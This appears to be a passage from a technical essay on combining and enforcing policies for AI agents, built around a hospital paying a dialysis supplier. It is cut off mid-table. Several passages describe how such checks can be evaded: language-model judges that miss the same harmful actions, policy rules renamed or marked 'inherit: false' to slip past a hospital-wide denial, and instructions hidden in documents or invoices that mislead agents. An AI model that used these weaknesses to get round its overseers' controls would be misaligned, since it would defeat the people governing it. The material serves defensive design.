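Suppose six domains must agree on a legitimate payment, and each correctly permits it 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all six permit it is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735

or about 74%. Out of 1,000 legitimate payments, about 265 would stop, even though each domain wrongly refuses only about 50. For 95% of legitimate payments to get through, each domain would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

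This figure depends on how much the domains' errors overlap. If all six domains wrongly block the same payments, 95% get through. If no two domains wrongly block the same payment, each blocks a different 5% and 70% get through.

Domains that use language models to check actions are likely to share some errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of pairs of models in a panel of nine. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. To get a rough sense of the effect, suppose the hospital's six domains all share one outcome 39% of the time and otherwise decide independently, which gives the same correlation between pairs. About 82% of legitimate payments would then get through:

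0.39 × 0.95 + 0.61 × 0.735 ≈ 0.82

This is only an illustration. Other patterns of error with the same correlation would give different results, and the panel's errors were not wrongful refusals of payments.

Making the domains more alike would be a poor way to reduce wrongful refusals, because they would then also miss the same violations. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested language-model judges on 560 agent actions that a check should block. Two judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and 5.2% got past both, though independent errors would predict only 1.1%. A set of fixed rules paired with one judge missed 1.3%, close to the prediction for independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a unanimous verdict from ten judges provides about as much evidence as one from 3.5 independent judges. The choice of supplier may also matter, since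 *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more closely correlated among models from the same developer. If six offices all bought the same model, they would wrongly refuse fewer actions, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that an action is permissible.

A better remedy is to let uncertain checks raise a concern without blocking the action. *CivicShield* (2026) proposes seven layers of defence for government chatbots and estimates that each would wrongly stop between 0% and 3.5% of legitimate requests. If every layer could block on its own, the combined rate would be about 7.8%, which the paper calls unacceptable for a service whose users include elderly people and people with disabilities. Three layers therefore add to a risk score instead of blocking, and another runs only on risky requests. Assuming that 30% of the flags still lead to a block,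 the paper estimates a combined rate of 2.6%.

A simulation of four of the layers flagged 13.8% of legitimate requests and blocked 2.9%. These higher rates suggest that the initial estimates were too optimistic, but the simulation still supports flagging. At the hospital, the data protection office could return "approval required" when its classifier is unsure and deny only clear cases. The office should make that change itself, because otherwise somebody else would be weakening its veto.

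### When no action satisfies everyone

Better checks cannot help if the policies have no permitted action in common. Suppose the platform operator lets the agent make payments only between 18:00 and 22:00, when few people are using the system, and the finance office permits them only between 8:00 and 17:00, when an officer is on duty. Each policy is sensible, but together they block every payment.

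Work on the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a language for expressing permissions and duties for digital content, describes this situation formally. In *Axis-Aligned Semantics for ODRL* (2026), constraints on the same dimension, such as time, intersect. *Sort-Stratified Semantics for Temporal Conflict Detection in ODRL Policies* (2026) labels a pair of policies compatible, conflict or unknown, where conflict means that nothing can satisfy both. If the policies offer alternatives, they are compatible when at least one alternative from the first fits one from the second.

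The remedy is therefore to add an alternative. For example, the finance office could also permit evening payments that an officer approved during the day. The decision point should report an empty intersection differently from an ordinary denial, or staff may keep correcting invoices when the policies are at fault.

### A veto without a stake

A domain can also block actions that have little to do with it. Suppose the platform operator denies all attachments in an old file format because its preview tool can't open them. The supplier uses that format, so the payment stops. The hospital bears the cost of paying late, so the operator has little reason to fix the rule.

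Under the conjunctive rule, two organisations must both permit an interaction, so one misconfigured domain can block everything at its boundary. *Cross-Domain Governance* accepts this problem and argues that it is better than allowing something that one side never authorised. However, the essay lets the two sides agree on a different rule when getting things done matters more.

Inside one hospital, a narrower remedy is to limit each domain's veto to matters it is responsible for. The operator could still stop a payment if someone had tampered with the payment tool, but its objection to a file format would become a warning. A domain with too narrow a remit might then have to stay silent about a danger nobody foresaw. The hospital could reduce this risk by letting any domain refer objections outside its remit to a person.

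### Keep the record, delete the record

Even when every domain permits an action, the duties they attach to it can conflict. For example, the finance office might permit the payment if the hospital keeps the delivery list for seven years, while the data protection office permits it if the hospital deletes the list within 30 days.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses a policy language in which obl(*e*) is a duty to do *e* and obl(¬*e*) is a duty to refrain from it. If *e* is deleting the list within 30 days, the hospital has both duties. Collecting obligations, as AgentBound does, keeps both duties without resolving the conflict.

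Timing makes this conflict easy to overlook. If two contradictory duties were both due before the payment, the enforcement point could not carry out both, so the payment would stop. Here the duties are due later, so the enforcement point might only schedule them and allow the payment, and the conflict would appear a month later.

The decision point should therefore check whether the duties are compatible before it returns a permit. Often, the offices can resolve the conflict by stating their duties more precisely. The finance office needs proof of delivery and the data protection office wants the patient names removed, so the hospital could keep a redacted copy and delete the original. If both duties concern the same document, a higher authority may have to waive one of them.

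### Two permits on incompatible terms

Conditions on the payment itself can clash in the same way. Suppose the finance office permits the €40,000 payment only as a single transfer, while the platform operator permits it only in transfers of at most €25,000. Both decisions are permits, so a combining rule that uses only the decisions returns permit. The agent then has to break one of the conditions or not make the payment.

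*Cross-Domain Governance* discusses the case where two organisations must both agree to an action. If one permits it and the other denies it, the action stops. If both permit it but on different terms, neither organisation's rules settle which terms apply. The essay proposes that the two organisations agree beforehand on a contract that sets the conditions at their boundary and states who resolves a deadlock.

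Within the hospital, each permit has to include its conditions so that the decision point can find what satisfies all of them. The finance office's condition of a single €40,000 transfer exceeds the operator's €25,000 limit, so the decision point should report a conflict and list both conditions. The finance office could then accept two transfers, or the operator could raise its limit. The agent should not choose between the conditions, because neither the finance office nor the operator has authorised it to ignore the other's terms.

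### Is denial always safe?

The conjunctive rule favors inaction whenever the domains disagree. This works well when waiting does little harm, as with an order for office furniture, but it is harder to justify when the hospital has a duty to act.

Suppose the invoice is for dialysis filters, and the supplier will stop deliveries unless the hospital pays by Friday. The delivery list contains patient names, so the data protection office denies the payment. The denial protects the patients' privacy, but if nothing else happens, they may miss dialysis that the hospital has a duty to provide without interruption. The log would contain only a correct denial, because the agent never proposed "do nothing" as an action and no policy evaluated it.

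The denial can still be right, because the hospital has a duty to pay the supplier but not to send this list. It could remove the names or pay without the attachment. Refusing one action is safe as long as another permitted action can fulfil the duty in time.

Now suppose the supplier insists on the full list and will not extend the deadline. Paying would break the data protection rule, but refusing would break the duty to patients. The conjunctive rule still returns deny, without anyone having compared the two harms. Denial is therefore not always safe, though this does not mean the agent should pay. Someone with authority over both duties should decide.

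A denial can come with an obligation to notify that person. In Margheri and colleagues' example of an electronic prescription service, the system must inform a patient when it refuses an unauthorised attempt to access her data. The hospital could likewise require its system to alert the finance office and the data protection office whenever it denies a payment with a deadline, and to state the date and the consequence of missing it. The agent would also have to propose such payments several days early, since an alert on Friday afternoon would leave no time to find another way to pay.

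## How can a higher policy bind a lower one and still allow exceptions?

When two policies of equal rank clash, someone has to choose between them. An organisation can settle many clashes in advance by ranking its policies, so that a hospital-wide policy binds a department's policy, which binds a single agent's. But a rule for the whole hospital will sometimes be wrong for one department.

Suppose the €40,000 invoice comes from a contractor that delivers dialysis filters to patients' homes. Its drivers need names and addresses, so the delivery list has to contain them. The data protection office's hospital-wide rule still denies any payment with patient names attached. The office is willing to make an exception only for this contractor.

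### Ceilings and defaults

A lower policy can tighten a limit set by a higher one but not loosen it, because the smaller limit applies, as in AgentBound. If the hospital caps each payment at €60,000 and its purchasing department sets a cap of €20,000, the agent can pay at most €20,000 per payment. If the department sets a cap of €100,000 instead, the limit stays at €60,000.

A default is a value that applies until a lower policy replaces it. Suppose the hospital pays invoices after 30 days by default. A department can change this to 14 or 60 days, and the agent follows the department's value either way.

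A ceiling grants no permission by itself, so an agent under the €60,000 cap can make payments only if another policy gives it the payment tool.

Existing software uses both forms. Siddique (2026) compares several systems in *Proposal*, a design document for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. In EditorConfig, a file format for text-editor settings, the nearest file wins, so every higher setting is a default. In Azure Policy, Microsoft's system for controlling cloud resources, a lower level cannot loosen a denial from above. The nearest-file method does little harm for indent widths, but if a hospital used it for patient data, a lower-level policy could override the hospital's prohibition.

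### The same exception under three rules

"Most specific wins", one of the toolkit's conflict strategies, makes every higher rule a default that a more specific lower rule can override. "Highest level wins" makes every higher rule binding instead. A third option is to let a denial at any level win, so that lower levels can add restrictions but can't permit what a higher level denies.

| Situation | Most specific wins | Highest level wins | Any denial wins |
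|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital denies, department permits | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Hospital permits, department denies | Deny | Permit | Deny |

Under a "most specific wins" rule, the purchasing department can write a permit for the dialysis contractor and pay the same day. It can also write one for any other supplier, and the data protection office might never find out.

Under "highest level wins", the agent cannot make the payment until the data protection office changes its own rule. This protects patients better, but taken literally, the strategy also lets a higher-level permission override a lower-level denial. If the department has blocked a supplier for overcharging and a hospital-wide rule permits payments to all registered suppliers, the agent pays the supplier anyway. Letting any denial win avoids this, so it is the better rule for a hierarchy meant to limit the agent.

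The exception then has to be made in the higher policy. Microsoft's *ADR 0014* (2026), a record of a design decision for the toolkit, accepts the drawback that a team with a legitimate need must get the organisation to change the parent policy. If the data protection office takes three weeks to answer such requests, staff have a reason to send the list some other way.

The office could avoid rewriting its rule each time by having the rule return "approval required" for home deliveries and "deny" for everything else. Microsoft's *Tutorial 35* has rules of this kind at two levels. The platform team's on-call staff must approve web requests to external addresses, and a customer service manager must approve refunds above $500. Each approval covers one action, so it leaves no permanent gap in the policy, but someone has to be available to give it.

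### How Amazon combines limits with grants

The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) separates limits from grants in its Identity and Access Management (IAM) system. The basic rule for grants, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*, is that at least one policy must allow the request, and an explicit denial in any policy overrides the allow.

An organisation can then set limits on all its accounts through service control policies and resource control policies. When a user in such an account requests a resource that has no policy of its own, AWS requires an allow from the user's policies and from both kinds of organisation-wide policy. A permissions boundary sets a similar limit for one user. If *G* is what the user's own policies allow, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the limits and *D* is everything that any policy explicitly denies, the user may do

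(*G* ∩ *C*₁ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ) \ *D*

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent has a user identity on AWS. A dash means that the policy does not mention the action.

| Action | Agent's own policy | Permissions boundary | Organisation-wide limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a payment | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allowed |
| Read a delivery list | Allow | – | Allow | Refused |
| Read the patient register | – | Allow | Allow | Refused |
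| Delete the payment log | Allow | Allow | Deny | Refused |

The agent cannot read a delivery list because its boundary does not include that action. It cannot read the patient register because nobody granted it access, although every limit allows it. An administrator who removed the boundary would let the agent read delivery lists without granting any new permission. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* warns of this effect, which is easy to miss because removing the boundary looks like deleting an unused file.

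The boundary can have exceptions. A resource, such as the storage folder that holds the delivery lists, can have its own policy. According to AWS, an allow in that policy can succeed despite an "implicit deny" (the absence of an allow) in a permissions boundary, depending on the type of identity that makes the request. Whoever controls the storage folder may therefore be able to let the agent read a list that its boundary leaves out.

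An explicit denial would still stop the agent. The hospital should therefore write any limit that must always hold as an explicit denial, instead of relying on an omission. No separate allow can then create an exception, so the data protection office would have to narrow the denial itself to let the dialysis contractor through.

### Inheritance through folders in Microsoft's toolkit

The Agent Governance Toolkit can rank policies by their position in a folder tree. The hospital's policy file would be in the root folder and the purchasing department's in a subfolder. The toolkit uses this method if an administrator has configured a root folder and the request includes a path. Microsoft's draft specification, dated 16 May 2026, describes the following steps:

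1. The toolkit starts in the folder where the action takes place, goes up to the root and collects the policy files it finds.
2. It puts the root file first and the most specific file last. If a file contains the setting "inherit: false", the toolkit discards every file above it. It also leaves out files whose stated scope does not cover the path.
3. It merges the rules into one list. A lower rule with a new name joins the list. A lower rule with the same name as a higher one replaces it only if its author marked it as an override and the higher rule is not a denial.
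4. It sorts the list by priority, and the first rule that matches the action decides. If none matches, the toolkit applies the default action from the most specific file.

Suppose the hospital's root file has a denial called "no-patient-names" with priority 200. The purchasing department writes a permit with the same name, marks it as an override and gives it priority 300. The toolkit drops the department's rule and keeps the denial. The specification includes a similar test, in which a development team tries to override a ban on deleting resources.

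*ADR 0014* concludes from this protection that no policy in a subfolder can weaken a limit at the root, but the specification does not support this broad conclusion.

Suppose the department calls its permit "home-deliveries" instead, with the same priority of 300. Because the name is new, the merge step adds the rule to the list. The rule sorts above the denial and matches the payment, so the toolkit permits the payment without evaluating the denial. According to the specification, parent denials need protection because a child rule with a higher priority could otherwise override them, but the merge step protects a denial only from a child rule with the same name.

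This is an inference from the draft, and the draft's claim that a denial from any source blocks the action suggests otherwise. But the conformance requirements include evaluation by priority, with the first match deciding. An implementation could resolve this contradiction either way, so a hospital should test two such rules in its own installation before relying on the root denial.

The setting "inherit: false" explicitly removes the parent rules. In Siddique's example, the root file forbids agents to run shell commands, which are direct instructions to the operating system, but a sandbox folder opts out of inheritance and permits all tool calls. The expected result for a shell command there is "allow", so the override is deliberate. This makes sense for an isolated test area, but it also lets anyone who can edit a department's policy file remove the hospital's denials for that department.

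A department can also weaken the root policy by accident. Suppose the hospital's root file refuses every action that no rule covers, and a department adds a file with one harmless rule and no default. The most specific file determines the default, which is "allow" if that file doesn't set one. Actions that no rule covers would then be allowed.

The hospital could check every policy file before it takes effect. The check would reject "inherit: false" outside approved folders, require every file to state its default, and flag any department permit that has a higher priority than a hospital denial. Siddique's plan includes a command that validates all the policy files in a repository, and these checks could conveniently be added to it.

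*Tutorial 35* uses a different engine from the same toolkit, with deny overrides as its strategy, so no permit can defeat the hospital's denial, whatever the permit's name or priority. However, each file names its own parent in a line beginning with "extends", so a team that leaves out the line inherits nothing. AWS's organisation-wide limits need no such line in the user's policy, because they apply to any account in the organisation.

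In June 2026, Microsoft announced that the toolkit's next version would adopt the Agent Control Specification, which defines eight points in an agent's work where a policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate. According to the technical documentation, *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the toolkit's folder discovery and merging still happen before the new engine receives the policy, so changing the engine will not settle how inheritance works. The hospital would have to repeat its tests after the upgrade.

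### How a stricter rule can disappear

The protection for parent denials can also loosen control. Suppose the hospital's root file denies payments above €100,000 in a rule called "payment-limit". The purchasing department writes its own "payment-limit" that denies payments above €20,000 and marks it as an override. The specification requires the toolkit to drop any override of a parent denial, even a stricter one. The toolkit therefore drops the department's limit, and the €40,000 payment passes the remaining limit without the department noticing.

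The toolkit would also drop the department's rule if its author forgot to mark it as an override, even where the parent rule is a permit. *ADR 0014* requires a warning in the log when the toolkit drops an attempted override of a denial, but the specification doesn't require one when the mark is missing. The person who wrote the rule may not see a warning in a log, so it is safer to reject the file and tell its author which rule clashes. The department could then rename its rule.

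Denials are the only parent rules with this protection. If the hospital uses the toolkit's "audit" action to limit what agents can pay without review, a department can replace that rule with a plain permit of the same name. The toolkit would still record every decision, but nothing would mark these payments for review.

Automated comparisons may miss the change. The toolkit has a function that tests whether one set of limits is stricter than another, and Microsoft recommends running it whenever someone changes the configuration. The specification defines this test as comparing how many text patterns each set blocks, but not which ones. A department could drop the pattern that catches patient numbers, add two irrelevant patterns, and still pass. The definition also leaves out the list of tools the agent may use, so a set of limits that adds the payment tool can count as stricter.

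### Priority inflation and errors at the top

Levels can compete for the highest number, just as independent offices can. If the hospital raises its denial to 1,000, the department can choose 1,001. *Tutorial 35* sensibly assigns 1,000 to the organisation's denials, 500 and 800 to the platform team, and 100 and 200 to the application team. But the specification accepts any whole number from any level, so this pattern lasts only as long as everyone follows it.

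If the toolkit compared levels before priorities, a department could not override the hospital's denials by giving its own rules a higher priority. The toolkit would evaluate all of the hospital's denials first, then the department's rules, and use priority numbers only to order rules within one level. A department could still give its own rules any priority it liked.

A hierarchy also spreads mistakes. *Tutorial 35* recommends inheritance because someone copying a security rule into 50 agents' configurations could forget one, whereas a change to a shared baseline reaches every agent automatically. But if someone at the finance office types €1,000 instead of €10,000 as the approval threshold, every purchasing agent in the hospital starts to hold routine orders, and no department can correct the error because the ceiling prevents departments from raising the threshold.

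A ceiling mistakenly set too high is harder to notice than one set too low. Suppose the finance office means to raise the payment ceiling from €60,000 to €65,000 but types €650,000. No orders stop, so nobody complains. Departments that relied on the hospital's ceiling lose their protection, but a department with its own €20,000 limit is unaffected. This is a reason to keep some local limits even when they seem redundant.

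The finance office can reduce both risks by applying a new baseline to one department first and comparing the decisions made under it with those made under the old one. The toolkit requires a version number for each set of limits and a way to list the differences between two versions. Anyone who checked that list would see the extra zero.

### Exceptions with credentials in AgenticRei

A prohibition becomes long and hard to read when every exception is written into it. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) proposes AgenticRei, which keeps the exception separate from the prohibition. It uses Rei, a policy language based on deontic logic, the logic of permission and duty. A rule called a meta-policy sets whether the exception or the prohibition prevails.

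In one of their examples, an organisation prohibits all agents from exporting regulated data. A separate rule permits the export if the agent presents a credential from a particular compliance authority. A meta-policy ranks this permission above the prohibition. The data protection office could write its exception in the same form:

- No agent may send a list that contains patient names.
- The purchasing agent may send one to the home-delivery contractor if it presents a credential from the data protection office.
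- The permission prevails over the prohibition.

When the agent proposes the payment, AgenticRei reduces the proposal to a subject, an action and a resource. It discards any credential from an issuer not trusted under the policy, then evaluates the rules outside the language model. If a valid credential remains, both the permission and the prohibition apply, and the meta-policy settles the conflict. Otherwise, the permission does not apply and the agent cannot send the list. The agent's claim to have the office's consent is not enough, because the credential must come from the issuer named in the policy.

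The meta-policy is more precise than a priority number because it ranks the permission above only one named prohibition. A permission with priority 300 outranks every rule below 300, which might include the finance office's rule denying duplicate invoices. The meta-policy does not change how the permission ranks against the finance office's rules.

Joshi and colleagues claim that engines with a flat list of rules cannot express such a policy. This claim seems too strong if only the decision matters, since an ordinary rule could deny any list with patient names unless the agent has the right credential. The meta-policy is easier to maintain, because the prohibition keeps its original wording, the exception has its own name, and deleting the exception restores the general rule.

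A credential can lift a prohibition. To waive only a duty, Rei has a separate device called a dispensation. In the paper's example from finance, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment without approval from a treasury authority. An approved payment carries a duty to file a report within 15 days with FinCEN, the US agency that collects reports on suspicious and large transactions. If the recipient belongs to a class that the law exempts, a dispensation waives the report but not the treasury's approval.

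At the hospital, the data protection office might permit home deliveries on condition that the hospital informs each patient whose details it sends. Patients enrolled in home dialysis have already been informed, so the office could add a dispensation for them. The hospital would still have to inform everyone else, and the dispensation would not let the agent send names to a different supplier.

Joshi and colleagues use their finance example to address "authority creep", in which staff relax an agent's limits a little at a time until it has far more power than anyone decided to give it. If the threshold is part of the policy, raising it requires authorisation and leaves a record. This works only if the hospital also controls who may write meta-policies. Otherwise, a department could rank its own permission above the data protection office's prohibition, which would give it the same power as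 under "most specific wins".

The paper allows a higher authority to govern meta-policies, but it leaves open how a lower authority could extend a parent's rules without overriding them. AgenticRei handles exceptions well once the right people have written the policy, but it does not yet solve the problem folder inheritance was meant to solve.

The prototype also simulates credential checks by matching the issuer's name instead of verifying a cryptographic signature. It attaches duties to the result it returns to the agent and tracks their deadlines, but the agent must carry them out. In preliminary measurements on one machine, decisions took less than 10 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Writing the rules may be one, because it takes expertise in both governance and logic, as the paper acknowledges.

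### Ranks that a model learns to follow

AI developers also train language models to rank instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains root-level rules that nobody using the model can override and defaults that users or developers can override. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists the levels from highest to lowest as root, system, developer and user.

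The distinction between ceilings and defaults applies here too. In an example from OpenAI, a hard limit applies when a user asks for help making a bomb. But a user who asks the model to "roast" them (insult them in fun) should generally get what they asked for, because the policy against abuse is only a default.

AWS and the *Model Spec* rank policies in similar ways but apply the ranking differently. In AWS, a program outside the model compares the policies, and a refused request does not run. Under the *Model Spec*, the model itself has to recognise which instruction ranks higher and follow it. OpenAI warns that a third party can mislead the model, for instance through malicious instructions hidden in a website, and states that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk. In its announcement of the Agent Control Specification, Microsoft calls rules in a system prompt (the developer's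 standing instructions to a model) useful but unenforceable.

The trained levels also don't match the hospital's structure. The finance office and the data protection office would both reach the model through the developer's instructions, so the hierarchy does not rank one above the other. The hospital could write its own order into those instructions, but the model would have to interpret it correctly on every invoice. Joshi and colleagues point to this weakness in A2AS, a security framework that places policies in the model's context. They note that differences in the model's reasoning can lead to partial compliance.

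Training can teach a model to apply a rule's purpose to cases its wording doesn't cover, which fixed rules can't do. OpenAI instructs its models to follow the spirit of higher-ranking instructions as well as the letter. Suppose the dialysis contractor's invoice asks for the whole patient register "for route planning", and the hospital's rules cover only delivery lists. A model that understands why the data protection office restricts those lists may decline to propose sending the register. An external check that permits anything the rules don't deny would allow it to be sent.

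The hospital can use both kinds of rank, training the model to make fewer bad proposals and using an external check to stop the rest. It should not count the model's proposal of a payment as a permit from the finance office or anyone else.

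## Whose policy prevails when an agent crosses trust zones?

The hospital can rank its own offices' policies, but not the bank's. Suppose every office has permitted the €40,000 payment to the dialysis contractor, and the delivery list stays inside the hospital. The agent still has to ask the bank, which is a separate trust zone, to move the money.

*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The IETF has not endorsed it, and it was due to expire on 16 September 2026. Within a trust zone, which the draft calls a trust domain, identities and credentials fall under one administration or under an agreement between several. Across the border between zones, neither side may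 assume that the other's memberships, credentials or policy statements are valid. The bank therefore can't rely on the purchasing agent's hospital account until it agrees to accept credentials that the hospital issues. Similarly, the finance director's approval is a decision within the hospital, but the bank can treat it only as a claim.

Two organisations can use the same communication protocol and still be in different trust zones. Each request needs a check, even between agents in the same zone.

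### Nested zones and peer zones

Zones are nested when one lies wholly inside another, as the purchasing department lies inside the hospital. The outer zone's policy limits what the zones inside it may permit. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, build this relationship into a programming language. An agent in their system acts by writing a short program, which a checker compares with the policy before the program runs. The program may start a sub-agent under the same policy or a stricter one, such as one that forbids any access to files or the network. A program that gives the sub-agent a looser policy fails the check, so the outermost limits hold however long the chain of sub-agents becomes.

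The hospital and the bank are peers, because neither lies inside the other. Neither can loosen the other's rules, such as the bank's limits or the hospital's data protection rules. Each zone's policy prevails on its own systems, so a payment that starts in one zone and ends in the other needs permission from both. The hospital's permission lets the request leave but does not oblige the bank to carry it out.

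One organisation can have authority over another on one matter and be its peer on another. The platform operator decides which tools the agent can use at all, so the hospital's zone lies inside the operator's for tool access. The operator has no such authority over patient data, and the data protection office need not accept a looser rule just because the agent runs on the operator's servers.

### One payment from the hospital to the bank

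Suppose the purchasing agent hands the payment to a sub-agent that does nothing else. Under King and colleagues' framework, the request would cross the border as follows:

1. The sub-agent presents its hospital credential and the intended payment to a gateway, which is an enforcement point at the edge of the zone.
2. The gateway checks the chain of delegation and the hospital's policy. It then asks an authorisation server to exchange the hospital credential for one that the bank accepts.
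3. The server issues a short-lived credential that covers only this purpose.
4. The request goes to the bank with the new credential and a record of who delegated what to whom.
5. The bank checks that nobody has revoked the credential and applies its own policy.
6. Both sides record the result.

At the bank, the sub-agent has only the authority that every link in this path allows, as under the conjunctive rule.

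The bank's special rules still start at €50,000, but it also screens every customer's transfers against a list of blocked accounts. The limits might then be:

| Link in the path | Largest payment | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Finance director | €60,000 | Any registered supplier |
| Purchasing agent | €50,000 | Suppliers of medical goods |
| Payment sub-agent | €45,000 | The dialysis contractor |
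| Bank, without special checks | Just under €50,000 | Any account that is not blocked |
| Combined | €45,000 | The dialysis contractor, if its account is not blocked |

The €40,000 payment can go ahead. If the contractor corrects the invoice to €47,000, the sub-agent can no longer pay it, although the finance director, the purchasing agent and the bank could all accept that amount. The purchasing agent's own limit is €50,000, so it can issue a new delegation for €47,000 but not for €55,000, even though the finance director's limit is higher.

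The calculation holds only if somebody enforces each limit. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, warn that systems often pass on only some of the conditions attached to a delegation. Suppose the new credential names the hospital's account but omits the €45,000 limit. The hospital's gateway still enforces the limit on requests that pass through it. But if someone steals the credential and contacts the bank directly, the bank applies only its own rules and may pay €49,000. The hospital should therefore have the limit written into the credential in a form the bank can check.

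### Adding delegation to existing permissions

The hospital already has rules about which employees may open which files, and rewriting them all for agents would be wasteful. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose a way to add agents to an existing permission system without changing anyone's current access. Their method works with systems that store permissions as relations, such as "the finance director is a viewer of the contracts folder".

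An agent must meet two conditions to open the folder. It needs a chain of delegation that starts with a person who may open the folder, and it needs an active session in a scope that covers the folder. A scope is a region of work, such as a department or project. If *H* is the set of people whom the existing rules allow, *C* the agents with a valid chain from one of those people, and *S* the agents with a session in the right scope, the new rule allows

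*H* ∪ (*C* ∩ *S*)

Suppose the finance director delegates to the purchasing agent until 17:00, and the purchasing agent delegates to a sub-agent. Both agents have sessions in the purchasing scope, so both can open the contracts folder. At 17:00, the director's delegation expires and both lose access, unless another authorised person has delegated to them. They lose it earlier if the director loses access to the folder, or if someone ends their sessions.

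Ibrahim and Li prove that the addition leaves every person's access unchanged, and that an agent cannot gain access without an authorised person at the start of its chain and an active session in a suitable scope. The proofs require the system to keep people and agents as separate types, so that an agent cannot be treated as the person who starts a chain. The extra checks seem fast enough for practical use. In the largest simulated system, with about 786,000 stored relations, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds.

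The method suits use within the hospital better than between the hospital and the bank, because it assumes one central trust zone. Ibrahim and Li leave the rigorous combination of several policies to future work. The method also has no general way to tell whether one scope is narrower than another, so someone at the hospital has to declare that "dialysis invoices" lies within "invoices" before the system can enforce the narrower scope.

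Another limit is that the method checks who passed on authority but not what influenced the decision to use it. In their example, a sub-agent that may only read files opens a malicious design document containing an instruction to copy the company's code to a live system. The sub-agent cannot obey, because nobody delegated that power to it. But the coordinating agent may delegate such tasks to a separate coding agent. If the sub-agent's summary misled the coordinating agent into doing so, every link in the new chain would be valid.

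Surapani and colleagues therefore separate two records that a decision point should evaluate together. A delegation graph records who holds authority and who gave it to them, while a provenance graph records where information came from and where it may go. A payment can be within every limit in the delegation graph and still result from an instruction that a fraudster hid in an invoice.

### How reading an invoice can stop a payment

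The Biba model, which K. J. Biba set out in a 1977 report for the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, ranks programs and data by trustworthiness. Computer scientists call this property integrity. If *i*(*x*) is the integrity level of *x*, the strict version of the model has two rules:

- No read down: an agent *a* may read data *d* only if *i*(*d*) ≥ *i*(*a*).
- No write up: an agent *a* may write to a system *s* only if *i*(*a*) ≥ *i*(*s*).

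Together, these rules stop untrustworthy information from reaching a trustworthy system, but they also stop the purchasing agent from doing its job. If the supplier's invoice has a low level and the bank's payment system a high one, the agent needs a low level to read the invoice and a high level to pay it, so it cannot do both.

A gentler version, the low-water-mark policy, lets an agent read anything but lowers its level to match the least trustworthy thing it has read:

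*i*(*a*) becomes min(*i*(*a*), *i*(*d*))

| Step | Level of the data or system | Agent's level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts work | – | High |
| It reads the hospital's purchase order | High | High |
| It reads the supplier's invoice | Low | Low |
| It tries to send the payment | High | Refused, still low |

The rule has no way to distinguish a legitimate invoice from a malicious one, so it treats the agent as compromised in either case, and the agent cannot complete the task of reading an invoice and paying it. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a security monitor at the boundary between an agent and other systems, makes the related criticism that methods that spread labels across the agent's whole context mark much of its output as untrusted, because tracking individual values through a language model remains an unsolved problem.

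Restarting the agent from its saved notes should not restore its level, or an attacker could wait for the restart. *Kairos* requires any location the agent writes to inherit the labels of everything the agent has read. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agents' memory, gives derived memory the lowest authority of its inputs and lets only the owner raise it. The hospital could use the same rule and have a finance officer review the invoice and restore the agent's right to pay, but then a person would have to review every invoice.

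*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes raising trust in information only when at least two independent sources support it. The sources must use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate administrations, so that one attacker cannot fake several sources. For example, a hospital checking an invoice could compare it with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record. But the delivery record adds no independent support if warehouse staff copy the amount from the invoice.

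Alternatively, a sub-agent can read the invoice and return only the amount. In Zhou and colleagues' system, a program can require a sub-agent to return a whole number and forbid it to do anything else. An instruction hidden in the invoice then cannot reach the main agent as text. The number still comes from the supplier, so the hospital has to check it against the order.

More precise labels would also help. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes labels that list everyone who could have influenced a value, and a value made by combining two others gets both lists. The payment amount might have the label {finance office, supplier}, while an account number from the hospital's own register has only {finance office}. The hospital could let the supplier influence the amount, up to the value of the order, but not the account number. Since nobody can reliably follow a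 value through the model, the gateway would compare the account number in the payment request with the one in the register.

Trustworthiness is separate from secrecy, and information can rank high on one and low on the other. The hospital's patient register is both trustworthy and secret, whereas a supplier's public catalogue is neither. Reading the register does not lower the agent's integrity level, but it restricts where the agent may send information afterwards. A bank could rank above the hospital for reliable payment records and still have no right to see a patient's name.

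The ranking is also a policy, so peers can disagree about it. The hospital may give its purchasing records a high integrity level, while the bank gives a low level to everything that arrives from outside. The Biba model applies whatever levels people assign but cannot make two organisations assign the same ones.

### An agent whose user belongs to two organisations

An agent can fall under two trust zones without crossing between them if the person it works for belongs to both. Morrison (2026) proposes rules for this case in *Policy Provision and Governance Inheritance from an Organisational Identity Substrate*, an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement. The current revision is dated 21 October 2026.

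In the draft, each organisation runs a service that recognises its members and supplies policies to their agents at the start of a session. The policies include a handbook of guidance, a list of standard procedures and a set of enforcement gates. Each gate is a rule that blocks certain tool calls, requires the user to confirm them, or allows and records them.

Suppose one of the hospital's purchasing officers also volunteers for a kidney patients' charity, and both organisations supply policies to her agent. The charity is in a dispute with the dialysis contractor and has a gate that blocks payments to the contractor.

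| Policy | How the draft combines it | Result for the officer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Handbooks | Both apply, and the organisation declared earlier prevails where sections conflict | The hospital's guidance on writing to suppliers prevails, if she has listed the hospital first |
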